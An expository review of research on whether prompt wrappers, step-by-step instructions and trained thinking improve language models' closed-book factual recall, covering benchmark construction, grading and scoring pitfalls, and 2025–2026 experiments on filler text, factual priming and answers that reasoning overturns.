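# Do Prompts and Reasoning Wrappers Make Language Models More Factually Accurate? Telling Real Gains from Benchmark Noise

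## Prompt wrappers and the measurement of factual accuracy

A language model answers factual questions using what it learned in training, which is stored in its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. People who build on these models often try to improve the answers without changing the weights. They add instructions to the prompt, have the model reason before it answers, or call it several times and compare the results. A wrapper, also called a scaffold or harness, is the prompt text and control flow added around the unchanged model. Claims about wrappers usually rest on a comparison of two scores. In a typical comparison on 100 factual questions, the model alone (the baseline) got 41% right, and the model with the wrapper got 44%.

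The three extra correct answers are a real gain only if a similar improvement would appear on fresh questions, and a test of 100 questions gives little assurance that it would. A 95% confidence interval is a range around a measured score, constructed so that it would contain the true score in about 95 of 100 repetitions of the test. For a score of 44 out of 100, the interval runs from roughly 34% to 54%. A difference is statistically significant if one at least that large would rarely occur by chance when the wrapper has no effect.

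Even a statistically significant difference could have an explanation other than better factual accuracy. The grader may have treated the two styles of answer differently, or the developer may have tried thirty prompts and reported the best. The wrapper may only have made the model guess where it used to decline. The questions may also not test facts.

### Kinds of wrapper

The lightest wrappers only add wording, such as an expert role or a plea to be careful. Some wording makes the model write out its reasoning, called a chain of thought, before the answer. Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, did this with the sentence "Let's think step by step". Their wrapper also made a second call, which fed the reasoning from the first call back to the model with a phrase such as "Therefore, the answer is". A parser then kept the first piece of text in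 the right format, so that "probably 375 and 376" became 375.

The phrase used to extract a model's answer has nothing to do with reasoning, but it can determine whether a wrapper appears to improve accuracy. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions with unstated intermediate steps, the baseline of Kojima and colleagues scored 12.7% with one phrase and 54.3% with another. Their step-by-step prompt scored 54.8% and 52.3% with the same two phrases. The wrapper therefore gained 42 points with the first phrase and lost two with the second.

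Developers train newer reasoning models to produce a chain of thought without an instruction in the prompt. This trained behavior is called thinking, and users can switch it on or off in some models.

Heavier wrappers call the model several times. They may sample many answers and take the most frequent, send a draft back for checking, or have copies of the model debate each other. Wrappers can also include rules about when to decline. In *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025) told most of their models to answer "only when you are sure of it" and otherwise to reply "I don't know". That instruction led GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4 to decline more than 80% of questions, so the researchers dropped it for those two models.

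Wrappers that add web search or documents differ from other wrappers because they bring in information that the model's weights may lack. Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) report in *SimpleQA Verified* that models score near-perfectly on their question set when allowed to use tools, while the best model they tested without tools scored 55.3%.

### From question to score

A closed-book question is one the model must answer without search or documents. The term goes back to *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters* (2020). These questions test parametric knowledge, the facts stored in the model's weights.

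*Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) sets out the procedure that most current tests follow. One of its questions asks which Dutch player scored an open-play goal against Argentina at the 2022 World Cup, and the reference answer is Wout Weghorst. A grader, in this case a second language model, compares the tested model's reply with the reference and marks it correct, incorrect or not attempted. "Virgil van Dijk and Wout Weghorst" counts as incorrect because half of it contradicts the reference, while a suggestion to look the game up online counts as not attempted. Older tests use a rule that compares strings of text instead of a grading model, and both kinds of grader make mistakes.

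Accuracy is the share of all questions that the model answers correctly, and the hallucination rate is the share it answers wrongly, so declining a question raises neither figure. Precision when answering is the share of attempted questions that the model answers correctly. These measures can rank the same models differently, as three models from the September 2025 results of Haas and colleagues show. Newer models have since replaced all three. The hallucination rates here were calculated from the published figures by subtraction.

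| Model | Questions answered | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Precision when answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 98.9% | 55.3% | 43.6% | 55.9% |
| GPT-4o | 97.0% | 34.4% | 62.6% | 35.5% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 35.5% | 19.2% | 16.3% | 54.1% |

Claude Opus 4 has the lowest accuracy of the three but also by far the fewest wrong answers. When it answers, it is right almost as often as Gemini 2.5 Pro.

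Many leaderboards combine accuracy *A* and precision *P* into an F-score, their harmonic mean, 2*AP*/(*A* + *P*). GPT-4o's F-score is 34.9 and Claude Opus 4's is 28.3, so GPT-4o ranks higher despite giving nearly four times as many wrong answers. Wei and colleagues note that a model that scores below 50% benefits from guessing whenever it is at least half sure. As an alternative, they suggest penalizing wrong answers. If a correct answer earns one point and a wrong one loses nine, only a model that is right on more than 90% of its attempts scores above zero, and none of the eight models they tested did.

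The same arithmetic applies to the wrapper example, where accuracy went from 41% to 44%. Suppose the model alone declined 20 of the 100 questions and got 39 wrong, and with the wrapper it declined 8 and got 48 wrong. Accuracy rises three points, but the hallucination rate rises nine and precision falls from 51% to 48%. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much a wrong answer harms the person who relies on it.

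### What the question sets measure

TriviaQA is the oldest set still in wide use. Joshi, Choi and colleagues (2017), in *TriviaQA*, collected 95,956 question-answer pairs from 14 trivia and quiz-league websites. One question asks which 1961 commando film the Dodecanese Campaign inspired (*The Guns of Navarone*). They designed the set to test reading comprehension and supplied documents with every question. Closed-book tests leave the documents out, so they measure recall of the kind of fact that quiz writers like. Answers are short free text and are scored by exact match, with alternative names listed on Wikipedia also accepted. Strong models have little left to gain on this set. Ma and Hewitt (2026), in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, measured GPT-5.2 at about 91%.

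Kwiatkowski, Palomaki and colleagues built *Natural Questions* (2019) from real Google queries. Annotators marked the answer to each query on a Wikipedia page, and the released dataset has 307,373 training examples. *Latent Retrieval for Weakly Supervised Open Domain Question Answering* (2019) introduced the version without documents, which keeps only answers of at most five tokens (words or pieces of words). Its test set has 3,610 questions. A typical question is "What does the zip in zip code stand for?"

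Scores on this set depend heavily on how strictly the scoring rule matches text. In Ma and Hewitt's tests, the open-weight model GPT-OSS-20B scored 6.0% under exact match. It scored 30.7% when a second model first extracted the answer from the reply and the rule then checked whether that answer contained the reference answer. A wrapper that only makes replies shorter could therefore raise the exact-match score a lot without helping the model recall any more facts.

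SimpleQA, built by Wei and colleagues at OpenAI, has 4,326 short questions with free-text answers about obscure facts, such as who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010. The annotators kept a question only if at least one of four replies from OpenAI models was wrong and a second annotator independently reached the same answer as the first. A third annotator then answered 1,000 of the finished questions, and the grading model marked 56 of those answers wrong. The team checked all 56 by hand and found that the grader had erred in 15 cases and the annotator in 13. The other 28 exposed real flaws in the data, so the team estimated that about 3% of the questions were faulty. That share is as large as the wrapper's gain in the opening example, although the faulty questions were the same with and without the wrapper.

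Haas and colleagues, at Google, found further trouble. Of the 4,326 questions, 119 asked for the founding dates of Colombian municipalities, and about a third of all answers were dates. Their cleaned set, SimpleQA Verified, keeps 1,000 questions. They got there in stages:

- One question per source document left 3,095. Removing near-duplicates, first by similarity of meaning and then by shared words, left 2,664.
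- Dropping questions whose source websites restrict use by AI developers left 1,855.
- Balancing topics and types of answer left 1,218.
- Removing questions whose sources conflicted or whose wording was ambiguous left 1,117, and removing numerical questions whose sources differed by more than 5% left 1,073.
- Discarding the questions that leading models all answered correctly left the final 1,000.

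They also changed the grading. Many numerical answers now have an accepted range. For example, if the answer is 8,282 UN volunteers, any number from 8,199 to 8,365 is correct. A reply that lists several guesses but gives no final answer counts as not attempted. Adding the ranges raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's F-score from 56.5 to 58.4 on the same 1,073 questions, which is about the size of the gain claimed for many wrappers.

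When choosing among similar questions for the cleaned set, Haas and colleagues preferred those that GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had all failed. GPT-4o then scored 3.5 points lower on the new set than on the old, and two later Claude models lost four points or slightly more. Some of that drop probably reflects the selection. This bias matters less when comparing the same model with and without a wrapper, and the set suits that comparison well because its questions are mostly plain recall. Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) count 903 of the 1,000 as single-step in *Thinking to Recall*.

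A newer closed-book set, FACTS Parametric, takes its questions from topics that many users have shown interest in. According to *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), Wikipedia must support every answer, so the facts were probably in a model's training data. It too keeps only questions that are hard for models.

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) contains 817 questions in 38 categories, written to bring out popular misconceptions, such as whether coughing can stop a heart attack. Models either write a full sentence or choose among given answers. A written answer counts as truthful if it asserts nothing false, so a model that replied "No comment" to every question would get a perfect score. *TruthfulQA* therefore also records whether answers are informative. The best combination, GPT-3 with a prompt that encouraged truthfulness, gave truthful answers to 58% of the questions, but answers both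 truthful and informative to only 21%. Changing the prompt affected the truthfulness score considerably but had little effect on the share of truthful and informative answers, so the truthfulness score alone would have suggested that the prompt made the model more accurate.

### Exam-style sets and the doubt about reasoning

Claims about factual accuracy often cite GPQA Diamond and MMLU-Pro, two sets of roughly graduate-level multiple-choice questions. A physics question may require the model to recall a constant, choose an equation, and work through the algebra. A higher score can come from improvement in any of these steps, or from better elimination of wrong options, and the total does not show which. *To CoT or not to CoT?* (Sprague, Yin and colleagues, 2024) offers a crude way to separate them for MMLU-Pro and its predecessor MMLU, splitting the questions by whether an equals sign appeared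 in the question or the model's reply. Questions in the equals-sign group accounted for most of the benefit from chain of thought, and for up to 95% of it on MMLU. A wrapper that raises an MMLU-Pro score may therefore have improved the model's algebra without improving its knowledge of facts.

Chain-of-thought prompting had its first successes in mathematics. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, put a handful of worked examples into the prompt and tested arithmetic, commonsense and symbolic tasks. The largest models' solve rate more than doubled on GSM8K, which consists of school-level word problems, but the gain was minimal on CommonsenseQA, whose questions often draw on prior knowledge. To check whether the prompts worked simply by helping the model reach knowledge from its training, they had it write its chain of thought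 after the answer, and the benefit on GSM8K disappeared. A few months later, the step-by-step sentence of Kojima and colleagues raised accuracy on GSM8K from 10.4% to 40.7% but lowered it on CommonsenseQA from 68.8% to 64.6%.

Sprague and colleagues gathered 1,218 comparisons of results with and without chain of thought from 110 papers. Chain of thought added an average of 14.2 points in symbolic tasks, 12.3 in mathematics and 6.9 in logic. On other tasks, average scores were 56.8% with it and 56.1% without. Their own tests of 14 models on 20 datasets showed a similar pattern.

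This is why few people expected reasoning to help with plain facts. Recalling who won an award in 2010 involves no intermediate steps, because the model either has the name stored or does not. But the evidence for that view was indirect. The tasks that Sprague and colleagues classified as encyclopedic knowledge usually came with documents to read, so their survey provided little evidence about closed-book recall.

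## How reasoning before the answer affects recall of facts

In 2026, several teams directly tested whether reasoning helps with plain facts. They gave closed-book questions to models that can answer with or without thinking, and compared the two sets of answers. Thinking usually raised accuracy, even on questions with no steps to work through.

Writing some text before the answer may help a language model recall a fact in two ways, neither of which involves deduction. First, it gives the model more computation. A model writes one token at a time, and for each token it passes everything written so far through a fixed number of layers, so a model that answers at once has only a fixed amount of computation before the first word of its answer. Second, the text becomes input for everything that follows, so a name or a date in it can act as a cue.

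Both effects require the fact to be stored in the model's weights. If the training data never contained the fact, generating more text can only produce a guess. The benefit of reasoning should therefore depend on how many of a model's errors involve facts it has stored but fails to produce.

### The same model with thinking on and off

Gekhman and colleagues tested three models with thinking switched on and off: Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B. The weights are the same in both conditions, so the stored facts are too. The team used the 1,000 questions of SimpleQA Verified and another 1,000 from EntityQuestions, a set built from templates such as "Who is the author of [X]?" The EntityQuestions sample has 250 questions each on authors, spouses, manufacturers and music labels. These relations have many possible answers, so a lucky guess is unlikely.

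The team sampled up to 100 answers per question in each condition and measured pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* sampled answers is correct. If *c* of *n* samples are correct, the standard estimate for a question is

pass@k = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*),

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. With 5 correct answers among 100, pass@1 is 5% and pass@10 is about 42%. Averaged over all questions, pass@1 is ordinary accuracy. At high *k* the measure shows whether the model can produce the correct answer at all, however rarely.

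Thinking raised pass@k for all three models on both sets. The gap often widened as *k* grew, and pass@k nearly doubled for Qwen3-32B on SimpleQA Verified. If thinking only made already likely answers more likely, the pass@k curves with and without thinking would tend to meet at high *k*, because enough direct attempts would eventually produce the same answers. The curves did not meet within 100 samples, and Gekhman and colleagues conclude that thinking helps models recall stored facts that they almost never recall when answering directly.

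Sampling settings may have contributed to the Qwen result. The team followed the developer's recommendations, which restricted each token to the most probable options that together cover 80% of the probability with thinking off and 95% with thinking on. The tighter limit cuts off rare answers and could by itself lower the thinking-off curve at high *k*. Gemini 2.5 Flash still gained from thinking with identical settings in both modes, so the settings cannot explain the whole pattern.

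Perhaps the gain came from the minority of questions that do need several steps. To check, the team used the labels in SimpleQA Verified that mark questions as multi-step or as requiring reasoning. They summarized the benefit of thinking in one number,

Ω = Σ *k* · *r*ₖ / Σ *k*,

where *r*ₖ is the relative gain in pass@k and both sums run from 1 to 100, so that high values of *k* count for more. The confidence intervals for simple and complex questions overlapped, and for Gemini 2.5 Pro the interval for complex questions included zero. There were few complex questions, so the test could have missed a moderate difference. It does show that the benefit is not confined to them. Ω was also smaller for models that were more accurate to begin with.

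The benefit is smaller at pass@1, which measures accuracy when each question is asked once. Without thinking, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 20.6% of SimpleQA Verified and 45.7% of the EntityQuestions sample correctly. With thinking, it answered 27.9% and 56.9% correctly, gains of roughly 7 and 11 points, although the thinking results come from slightly reduced sets of 975 and 961 questions.

### Extra computation

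To test whether additional computation helps by itself, Gekhman and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash write out its reasoning, replaced that text with "Let me think." repeated to the same length, and then had the model answer. Accuracy rose from 20.6% with thinking off to 26.2% with the repeated sentence on SimpleQA Verified, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on EntityQuestions.

The model may answer better in thinking mode because developers trained it more heavily in that mode, not because of the extra computation. To test this, the team ran a control in the same mode with an equally empty but much shorter trace, in which "Let me think." appeared only once. The long version consistently beat the short one, and that difference isolates the effect of length.

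For example, when asked what year the chemist Mary Engle Pennington entered the National Inventors Hall of Fame, the model answered 2019 with thinking off and 2018, the correct year, with thinking on. Its trace contained no useful facts. The model only restated the question and planned a search it couldn't run. It also answered 2018 with the long run of "Let me think." but gave a wrong answer with the single sentence.

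On SimpleQA Verified, the benefit grew with the length of the dummy text up to 2,048 tokens, then fell steadily at 4,096, 8,192 and 16,384. No length matched real reasoning on Ω, the measure that favours high *k*. At pass@1, however, dummy text achieved most of the improvement, with 5.6 of roughly 7 points on SimpleQA Verified and 9.7 of roughly 11 on EntityQuestions. When accuracy rises after a developer adds an elaborate reasoning routine, the length of the routine's output may therefore account for much of the gain.

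Earlier studies found no benefit from filler, including the original chain-of-thought study by Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), which tested models that had not been trained in thinking. *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) placed dots, numbers or letters between the question and the cue for the answer, and reports that this filler now helps several large open-weight models, though not all. On a task that asks for the sum of two numbers the model must first recall, DeepSeek rose from 21.1% to 24.1% with 50 dots, and Kimi rose from 27.3% to 35.6% with a count to 50. Qwen 3 480B gained nothing on that task and a few points on another, about the positions of letters.

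Filler did not help when it came before the question. This fits the computational explanation, since a model that reads from left to right cannot work on a question it has not yet seen. But adding two recalled numbers requires calculation as well as recall, so these results support the general mechanism more than its role in recalling single facts.

### Related facts as cues

The traces that Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote rarely contained anything like a derivation. They listed candidate answers, planned searches and mentioned facts related to the question. Gekhman and colleagues suspected that the related facts made the answer easier to retrieve, an effect they call factual priming. They tested this in four steps:

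- A language model extracted every self-contained factual statement from the trace.
- A second pass removed statements that only repeated the question.
- A third pass removed statements that gave the answer away. It ran once for the correct answer and once for the answer the model had given, which was sometimes a different one.
- Gemini 2.5 Flash then answered the question again with thinking off and the remaining facts in its prompt.

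Because a longer prompt also means more computation, the team ran a control that replaced the facts with the sentence "There is no factual information in the context." repeated to the same length. The real facts led to considerably higher pass@k than this dummy text. In a parallel test with thinking on, the team replaced the reasoning trace with the fact list. The facts again outperformed dummy text of equal length, and on EntityQuestions the short list did as well as full reasoning.

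The worked example is the question "What is the name of the 10th King of Nepal?" With thinking off, the model incorrectly answered "Jitari Malla". With thinking on, it listed the kings in order and reached the correct answer, Birendra Bir Bikram Shah Dev. The researchers extracted this list and filtered out the statement that named Birendra as the tenth king. When given the other nine kings with thinking off, the model answered correctly. When given dummy text of the same length instead, it named the seventh king.

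The Nepal example is a favourable case because the kings form a numbered succession, so recalling one is a strong cue for the next. Few questions about awards or founding dates come with such a sequence, so the averages over 2,000 questions are better evidence.

A fact list that leaked the answer would produce the same averages, so the result depends on the filter. The filter deliberately kept statements that mentioned the answer in another context. In a stricter version, the team removed every statement that mentioned the answer. Performance dropped somewhat but was still much better than with the dummy text, so leaked answers do not explain the effect.

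### False facts in the reasoning

The cues a model generates for itself can be false. Gekhman and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Flash with web search to check every fact extracted from all 100 traces for each question. They dropped traces with no checkable facts and sorted the rest into those with only correct facts and those with at least one false fact.

On SimpleQA Verified, 41.4% of the traces without a false fact ended in a correct answer, compared with 26.4% of the traces with one. On EntityQuestions, the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%, respectively. Question difficulty could explain this gap even if the false facts don't cause the wrong answers, because obscure questions make both more likely.

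The team therefore compared clean traces with traces containing a false fact on the same question. They kept questions with at least ten traces of each kind and excluded those on which both kinds were always right or always wrong. For each remaining question, they plotted the success rate of clean traces on the horizontal axis and that of traces with a false fact on the vertical axis. If false facts made no difference, the points would scatter around a line with slope 1. The fitted slopes were 0.84 and 0.86, which the team interprets as a harmful effect of false facts that remains after controlling for question difficulty.

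That reading is plausible, but the check is weaker than it looks. Some of the success rates rest on as few as ten traces, and random error in the horizontal values flattens a fitted line even when the true rates are equal. The average difference per question would be a cleaner test. The researchers also instructed the checker to label a fact incorrect if it found no evidence, so true but obscure facts could have ended up in the false group. They inspected 20 of its verdicts by hand and agreed with all of them, which is reassuring, but the sample is small. And because they compared traces the model happened to write, something else, such as an early confusion between two people, could have caused both the false fact and the wrong answer.

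Using these findings to select better traces might raise accuracy. The team simulated this with their existing samples by calculating how often a randomly chosen trace of each kind ended in a correct answer.

| Traces kept | SimpleQA Verified | EntityQuestions |
|---|---|---|
| All | 27.9% | 56.9% |
| Those that state facts | 30.2% | 58.4% |
| Those whose stated facts are all correct | 31.3% | 59.8% |

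Keeping only traces with correct facts adds about three points on each set. But this selection uses a checker that brings in outside information by searching the web, and a system with web search could look up the answer instead. A wrapper without search could still keep traces that state facts, without checking them. In the simulation, this weaker rule added 2.3 and 1.5 points.

### Facts that a model stores but does not produce

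Reasoning can help recall only if models store many facts that they fail to produce. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues tried to count these facts in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026). They built a set of 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and asked 13 models ten questions about each fact, with eight responses per question.

One of the facts is that the bassist Bobby Paterson formed the band Love and Money with three former members of Friends Again. To test whether a model stores this fact, the researchers gave it the Wikipedia passage up to where Paterson's name appears and had it continue the text. In a second version, they replaced the unfinished sentence with a question about the bassist. They tested recall by asking about the fact without the passage. The answer to two of these questions is the bassist, and the answer to two in the reverse direction is the band.

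The grade of a question *q* is the share of gradable responses that are correct, *g*(*q*) = *c* / (*c* + *i*), where *c* and *i* count correct and incorrect responses. From this come two definitions:

- A model encodes a fact if *g*(*q*) exceeds 0.5 on at least one of the two questions that include the passage. This test always runs without thinking.
- A model knows a fact if *g*(*q*) exceeds 0.5 on all four questions that omit the passage. This test runs both with and without thinking.

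By these definitions, frontier models such as Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 encoded 95–98% of the facts. They failed to recall 26–34% without thinking and 11–12% with it. Among models trained to think, thinking recovered 40–65% of the facts that the model encoded but did not know directly, and less than 20% of the facts it did not encode. One would expect this difference if thinking mainly helps a model retrieve facts it already has.

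Part of the gap between encoding and knowledge arises because the definition of knowledge is stricter. A fact counts as encoded after one success out of two, but as known only after four out of four. A model may also complete some passages from clues in the surrounding text, although the researchers tried to exclude facts that a reader could guess. The facts all come from Wikipedia, which developers probably weight heavily in training, so the 95–98% figure can't be assumed to hold for the obscure facts in SimpleQA.

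Calderon and colleagues also found that recall fails more often for rare facts. They compared facts from the most and least visited fifths of the Wikipedia pages. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 99.5% of the popular facts and 94.5% of the rare ones, but of the facts it encoded, it directly recalled 84.6% of the popular ones and only 63.3% of the rare ones. Thinking added 20.1 points for rare facts and 11.3 for popular ones.

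Reverse questions show a similar pattern. GPT-5 directly recalled 82.9% of its encoded facts when the question followed the order of the Wikipedia text, and 74% when the question reversed it. Thinking reduced this gap from nine points to two. In multiple-choice form, reverse questions were about as easy as the others or easier, so the models could recognize answers they had trouble producing. Wrapper tests that use only popular facts in familiar phrasing may therefore understate the gain from reasoning, and tests of rare facts may show an unusually large one.

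### Trained thinking and prompted reasoning

Calderon and colleagues use "thinking" for both trained and prompted reasoning. The Gemini 2.5, Gemini 3 and GPT-5 models were trained to reason before answering. GPT-4.1 and the Gemma 3 models were not, and were instead prompted to reason, so only their results show the effect of a prompt alone. The table separates the two groups. Its last column, calculated from the published percentages, gives the facts recalled only with reasoning as a share of all encoded facts that the model did not recall directly.

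| Model | Source of the reasoning | Encoded | Recalled directly | Recalled only with reasoning | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | training | 98.1% | 72.2% | 14.9% | 58% |
| GPT-5 | training | 95.3% | 61.6% | 21.5% | 64% |
| GPT-5.2 | training | 92.1% | 56.6% | 17.9% | 50% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | training | 91.1% | 45.0% | 19.2% | 42% |
| GPT-4.1 | prompt | 95.6% | 65.7% | 10.3% | 34% |
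| GPT-4.1 mini | prompt | 83.8% | 41.1% | 14.6% | 34% |
| Gemma 3 27B | prompt | 76.4% | 36.2% | 8.6% | 21% |
| Gemma 3 4B | prompt | 42.9% | 10.4% | 3.6% | 11% |

GPT-5 and GPT-4.1 encode almost the same share of the facts, and GPT-4.1 recalls slightly more of them directly. But trained thinking recovered nearly two thirds of the facts GPT-5 missed, while a reasoning prompt recovered about one third of those GPT-4.1 missed.

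Even the lower figures overstate how much the prompts help. The table counts a fact as recovered if the model knows it only with reasoning, but it does not subtract facts that the model knows only without reasoning. Some facts would also cross the threshold by chance between two runs of the same condition.

In their appendices, Calderon and colleagues estimated how many questions a model would get right at least once in eight attempts, and how many it would get right nearly every time. Trained thinking increased both numbers. Prompted reasoning increased both modestly for GPT-4.1. For the Gemma 3 models with 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters, it increased the number of questions answered correctly at least once but reduced the number answered correctly nearly every time. The prompt seems to have made these models' answers more varied without making them more reliable, which is little use to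 someone who asks a question only once.

The researchers call this evidence suggestive, because the two groups of models also differ in size, data and other training. *From Storage to Access* (Ying, Yang and colleagues, 2026) offers a closer comparison between two Qwen models of similar size. A reasoning prompt lowered the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B by 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 points on three sets of single-step questions. Native thinking raised the accuracy of Qwen3-8B by 3.0 points on Natural Questions, 9.2 on TriviaQA and 2.7 on PopQA, a set of questions about entities of varying popularity. Every prompt included up to ten related facts from a database, so the test was not closed-book. None of these facts contained the answer, but they may have provided some of the cues that reasoning would otherwise have to supply.

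In *Beyond Reasoning*, Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026) gave closed-book questions to versions of Llama 3.1, OLMo 2 and Qwen2.5 with seven to eight billion parameters. Chain-of-thought prompting helped for some combinations of model and question set but not others. Training the models to answer directly, with a reward for each correct answer and no reasoning text, worked much better. On Natural Questions, this training raised Llama's score from 30.2% to 46.4%, even though the researchers had removed every test question about a fact that appeared in the training questions.

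Training can improve a model's access to its stored facts without having it write anything before the answer, but wrappers can't do this because they don't change the model's weights. Most of the newly correct answers were already available to the original models, which came close to the trained ones when sampled 256 times per question.

In the same experiment, the trained model correctly answered 6–13% of the questions that the original model had failed in all 128 samples. So when a model fails 100 direct attempts, as in the tests by Gekhman and colleagues, this doesn't prove that it can't recall the fact without reasoning, because it may still do so very rarely.

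### Correct answers that thinking overturns

Reasoning before the answer can raise a model's average accuracy while making it miss many questions it would otherwise answer correctly. *Mitigating Factual Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models via Mixed-Mode Advantage Regularization* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compared Qwen3 models' results on each TriviaQA question with thinking on and off.

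| Model | Wrong answers that thinking corrected | Right answers that thinking overturned | Net gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 12.32% | 5.38% | 6.94 |
| Qwen3-4B | 12.15% | 5.83% | 6.32 |
| Qwen3-8B | 11.74% | 7.50% | 4.24 |
| Qwen3-14B | 10.45% | 6.75% | 3.70 |
| Qwen3-32B | 10.22% | 6.27% | 3.95 |

These are percentages of all questions. Qwen3-8B answered about 52% correctly without thinking, so thinking overturned roughly one in seven of its correct answers.

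For example, the researchers asked the model which country administers Christmas Island. It correctly answered Australia with thinking off, but with thinking on it confused the island with British territories and answered the United Kingdom. Reasoning traces of this kind often contained phrases such as "But wait" and "Hmm, not sure". This resembles the pattern Gekhman and colleagues found for false intermediate facts, except that here the correct direct answer shows that the model had access to the fact.

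Some reversals are due to chance rather than thinking. Both modes choose tokens partly at random, so two runs in the same mode would also disagree on some questions. The net gain is more reliable than the separate counts of answers that changed from wrong to right and from right to wrong. Separating the errors caused by thinking from random variation would require several samples per question in each mode.

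On harder questions, thinking produced almost no net gain. It raised accuracy on SimpleQA Verified from 3.8% to 4.1% for Qwen3-4B and from 4.1% to 4.6% for Qwen3-8B, or three and five questions out of 1,000. Small models probably store few of these obscure facts, and reasoning cannot retrieve facts a model has not stored. In tests by Calderon and colleagues, Gemma 3 4B, a model of similar size, encoded only 43% of the easier Wikipedia facts.

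Wang and colleagues trained a small separate classifier to let the model think only on questions where thinking would help. With the classifier, both Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B did better than when they never thought, but worse than when they always thought. Across six question sets, Qwen3-4B averaged 21.5% with the classifier and 22.8% when it always thought. For Qwen3-8B, the averages were 26.6% and 27.6%. The classifier could not predict well enough which questions the model would answer worse after thinking.

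Questions about things that do not exist are another weakness, because no related fact can lead to a correct answer. *PhantomBench* (2026) reports that reasoning models hallucinated more on such questions than models without reasoning. But GPT-OSS-20B hallucinated less at its medium reasoning level than at its low one, although it often ran past the token limit at the medium and high levels. Reasoning models may therefore hallucinate more because of their training rather than the amount of text they write before answering.

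### Testing the models of late 2026

All of these measurements come from models released by the end of 2025, and developers have since replaced most of the commercial ones. It is hard to predict whether reasoning will help newer models more or less. Gekhman and colleagues found smaller relative gains in more capable models, which suggests that the benefit shrinks as direct recall improves. But Gemini 3 Pro, the strongest model that Calderon and colleagues tested, still needed thinking to recall 15% of the facts.

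Repeating the experiments on newer models is difficult because their reasoning cannot always be turned off. *Seeing Right, Writing Wrong* (2026), a study of questions about images, tried the lowest reasoning setting on six commercial models. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8-Max stopped reasoning entirely, and GPT-6 Astra almost entirely. On one set of questions, Claude Opus 5.5 still produced hidden reasoning in 22.8% of calls, down from 77.6%. Gemini 4 Argon did not accept the setting.

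Models can also reason in the response itself. In *Thinking Inertia*, Lei, Lin and colleagues (2026) turned thinking off, or set it to its minimum, in six models and examined what the models wrote before the final answer. On yes-or-no questions, most of the models usually gave only the answer. DeepSeek-V4-Flash wrote out its reasoning in 99.9% of responses to open-ended mathematics problems and 83% of responses to multiple-choice humanities questions. Qwen3-32B did so in 4% of responses to the humanities questions.

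The study did not include short open questions about facts, so the size of the problem on such questions is unknown. Where it occurs, answers meant to be direct already benefit from some reasoning, so the comparison understates what reasoning contributes. Calderon and colleagues reduced this risk by telling every model to reply with only the answer.

Many current models think before they answer unless the user turns thinking off, so a wrapper's baseline already includes most of the gain from trained thinking. Telling the model to reason first therefore adds much less. Ma and Hewitt found that a step-by-step cue improved GPT-OSS-20B, which already thinks, by only about one point.

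## Step-by-step instructions, expert roles and other added wording

The one-point gain for GPT-OSS-20B is typical of what a step-by-step instruction does for a model that already generates reasoning before it answers. Ma and Hewitt tested four such models on TriviaQA and Natural Questions, and the instruction added 0.8 points on average. Both versions of the prompt told the model to give its final answer inside a pair of tags, and the only difference was that one first told it to "think step-by-step".

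The table shows scores without and with the instruction. On the two factual sets, a second model extracted the answer from each reply before scoring. MATH, a set of competition problems, is included for contrast.

| Model | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 12.7% → 12.8% | 7.4% → 7.6% | 64.9% → 64.3% |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | 55.1% → 56.1% | 28.0% → 28.7% | 85.8% → 84.8% |
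| GPT-OSS-20B | 60.1% → 61.2% | 30.7% → 32.0% | 80.9% → 80.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 90.8% → 91.5% | 57.0% → 58.1% | 90.4% → 91.6% |

All eight factual scores rose, four of them by a statistically significant amount. GPT-OSS-20B's 1.1-point gain on TriviaQA was significant, but its larger 1.3-point gain on Natural Questions was not, probably because that dataset has fewer questions.

Ma and Hewitt argue that reasoning models already reason as well as they can on mathematics, which developers train them to do, but not on factual questions. The table only partly supports this. With the instruction, three of the four models scored slightly lower on MATH, but GPT-5.2, the strongest, gained 1.2 points, more than on either factual set.

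Thinking affects factual accuracy far more than an instruction to think does. When Ma and Hewitt made the three open-weight models skip their thinking, factual scores fell by an average of 6.9 points, while the instruction added only 0.7 for the same models. GPT-OSS-20B lost 14.9 points on TriviaQA without thinking. The smallest model lost less than one point on either dataset, perhaps because it stores few of the facts.

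The small gain may simply come from longer reasoning. Ma and Hewitt found that the instruction lengthened reasoning by 11–12% on all five question sets, though they measured this only on a version of GPT-OSS-20B that they had trained further.

In the further training, the model was trained on TriviaQA questions and received a full point when its answer matched the reference exactly, or half a point when the answer contained the reference along with other text. Exact match on the test questions rose from 36.5% to 63.6%, a gain of 27.1 points, while the extracted-answer score rose from 60.1% to 70.0%, a gain of 9.9 points. Much of the exact-match gain therefore came from the model learning to reply with just the answer, as the reward encouraged. On SimpleQA, the extracted-answer score rose by 0.6 points, which was not significant.

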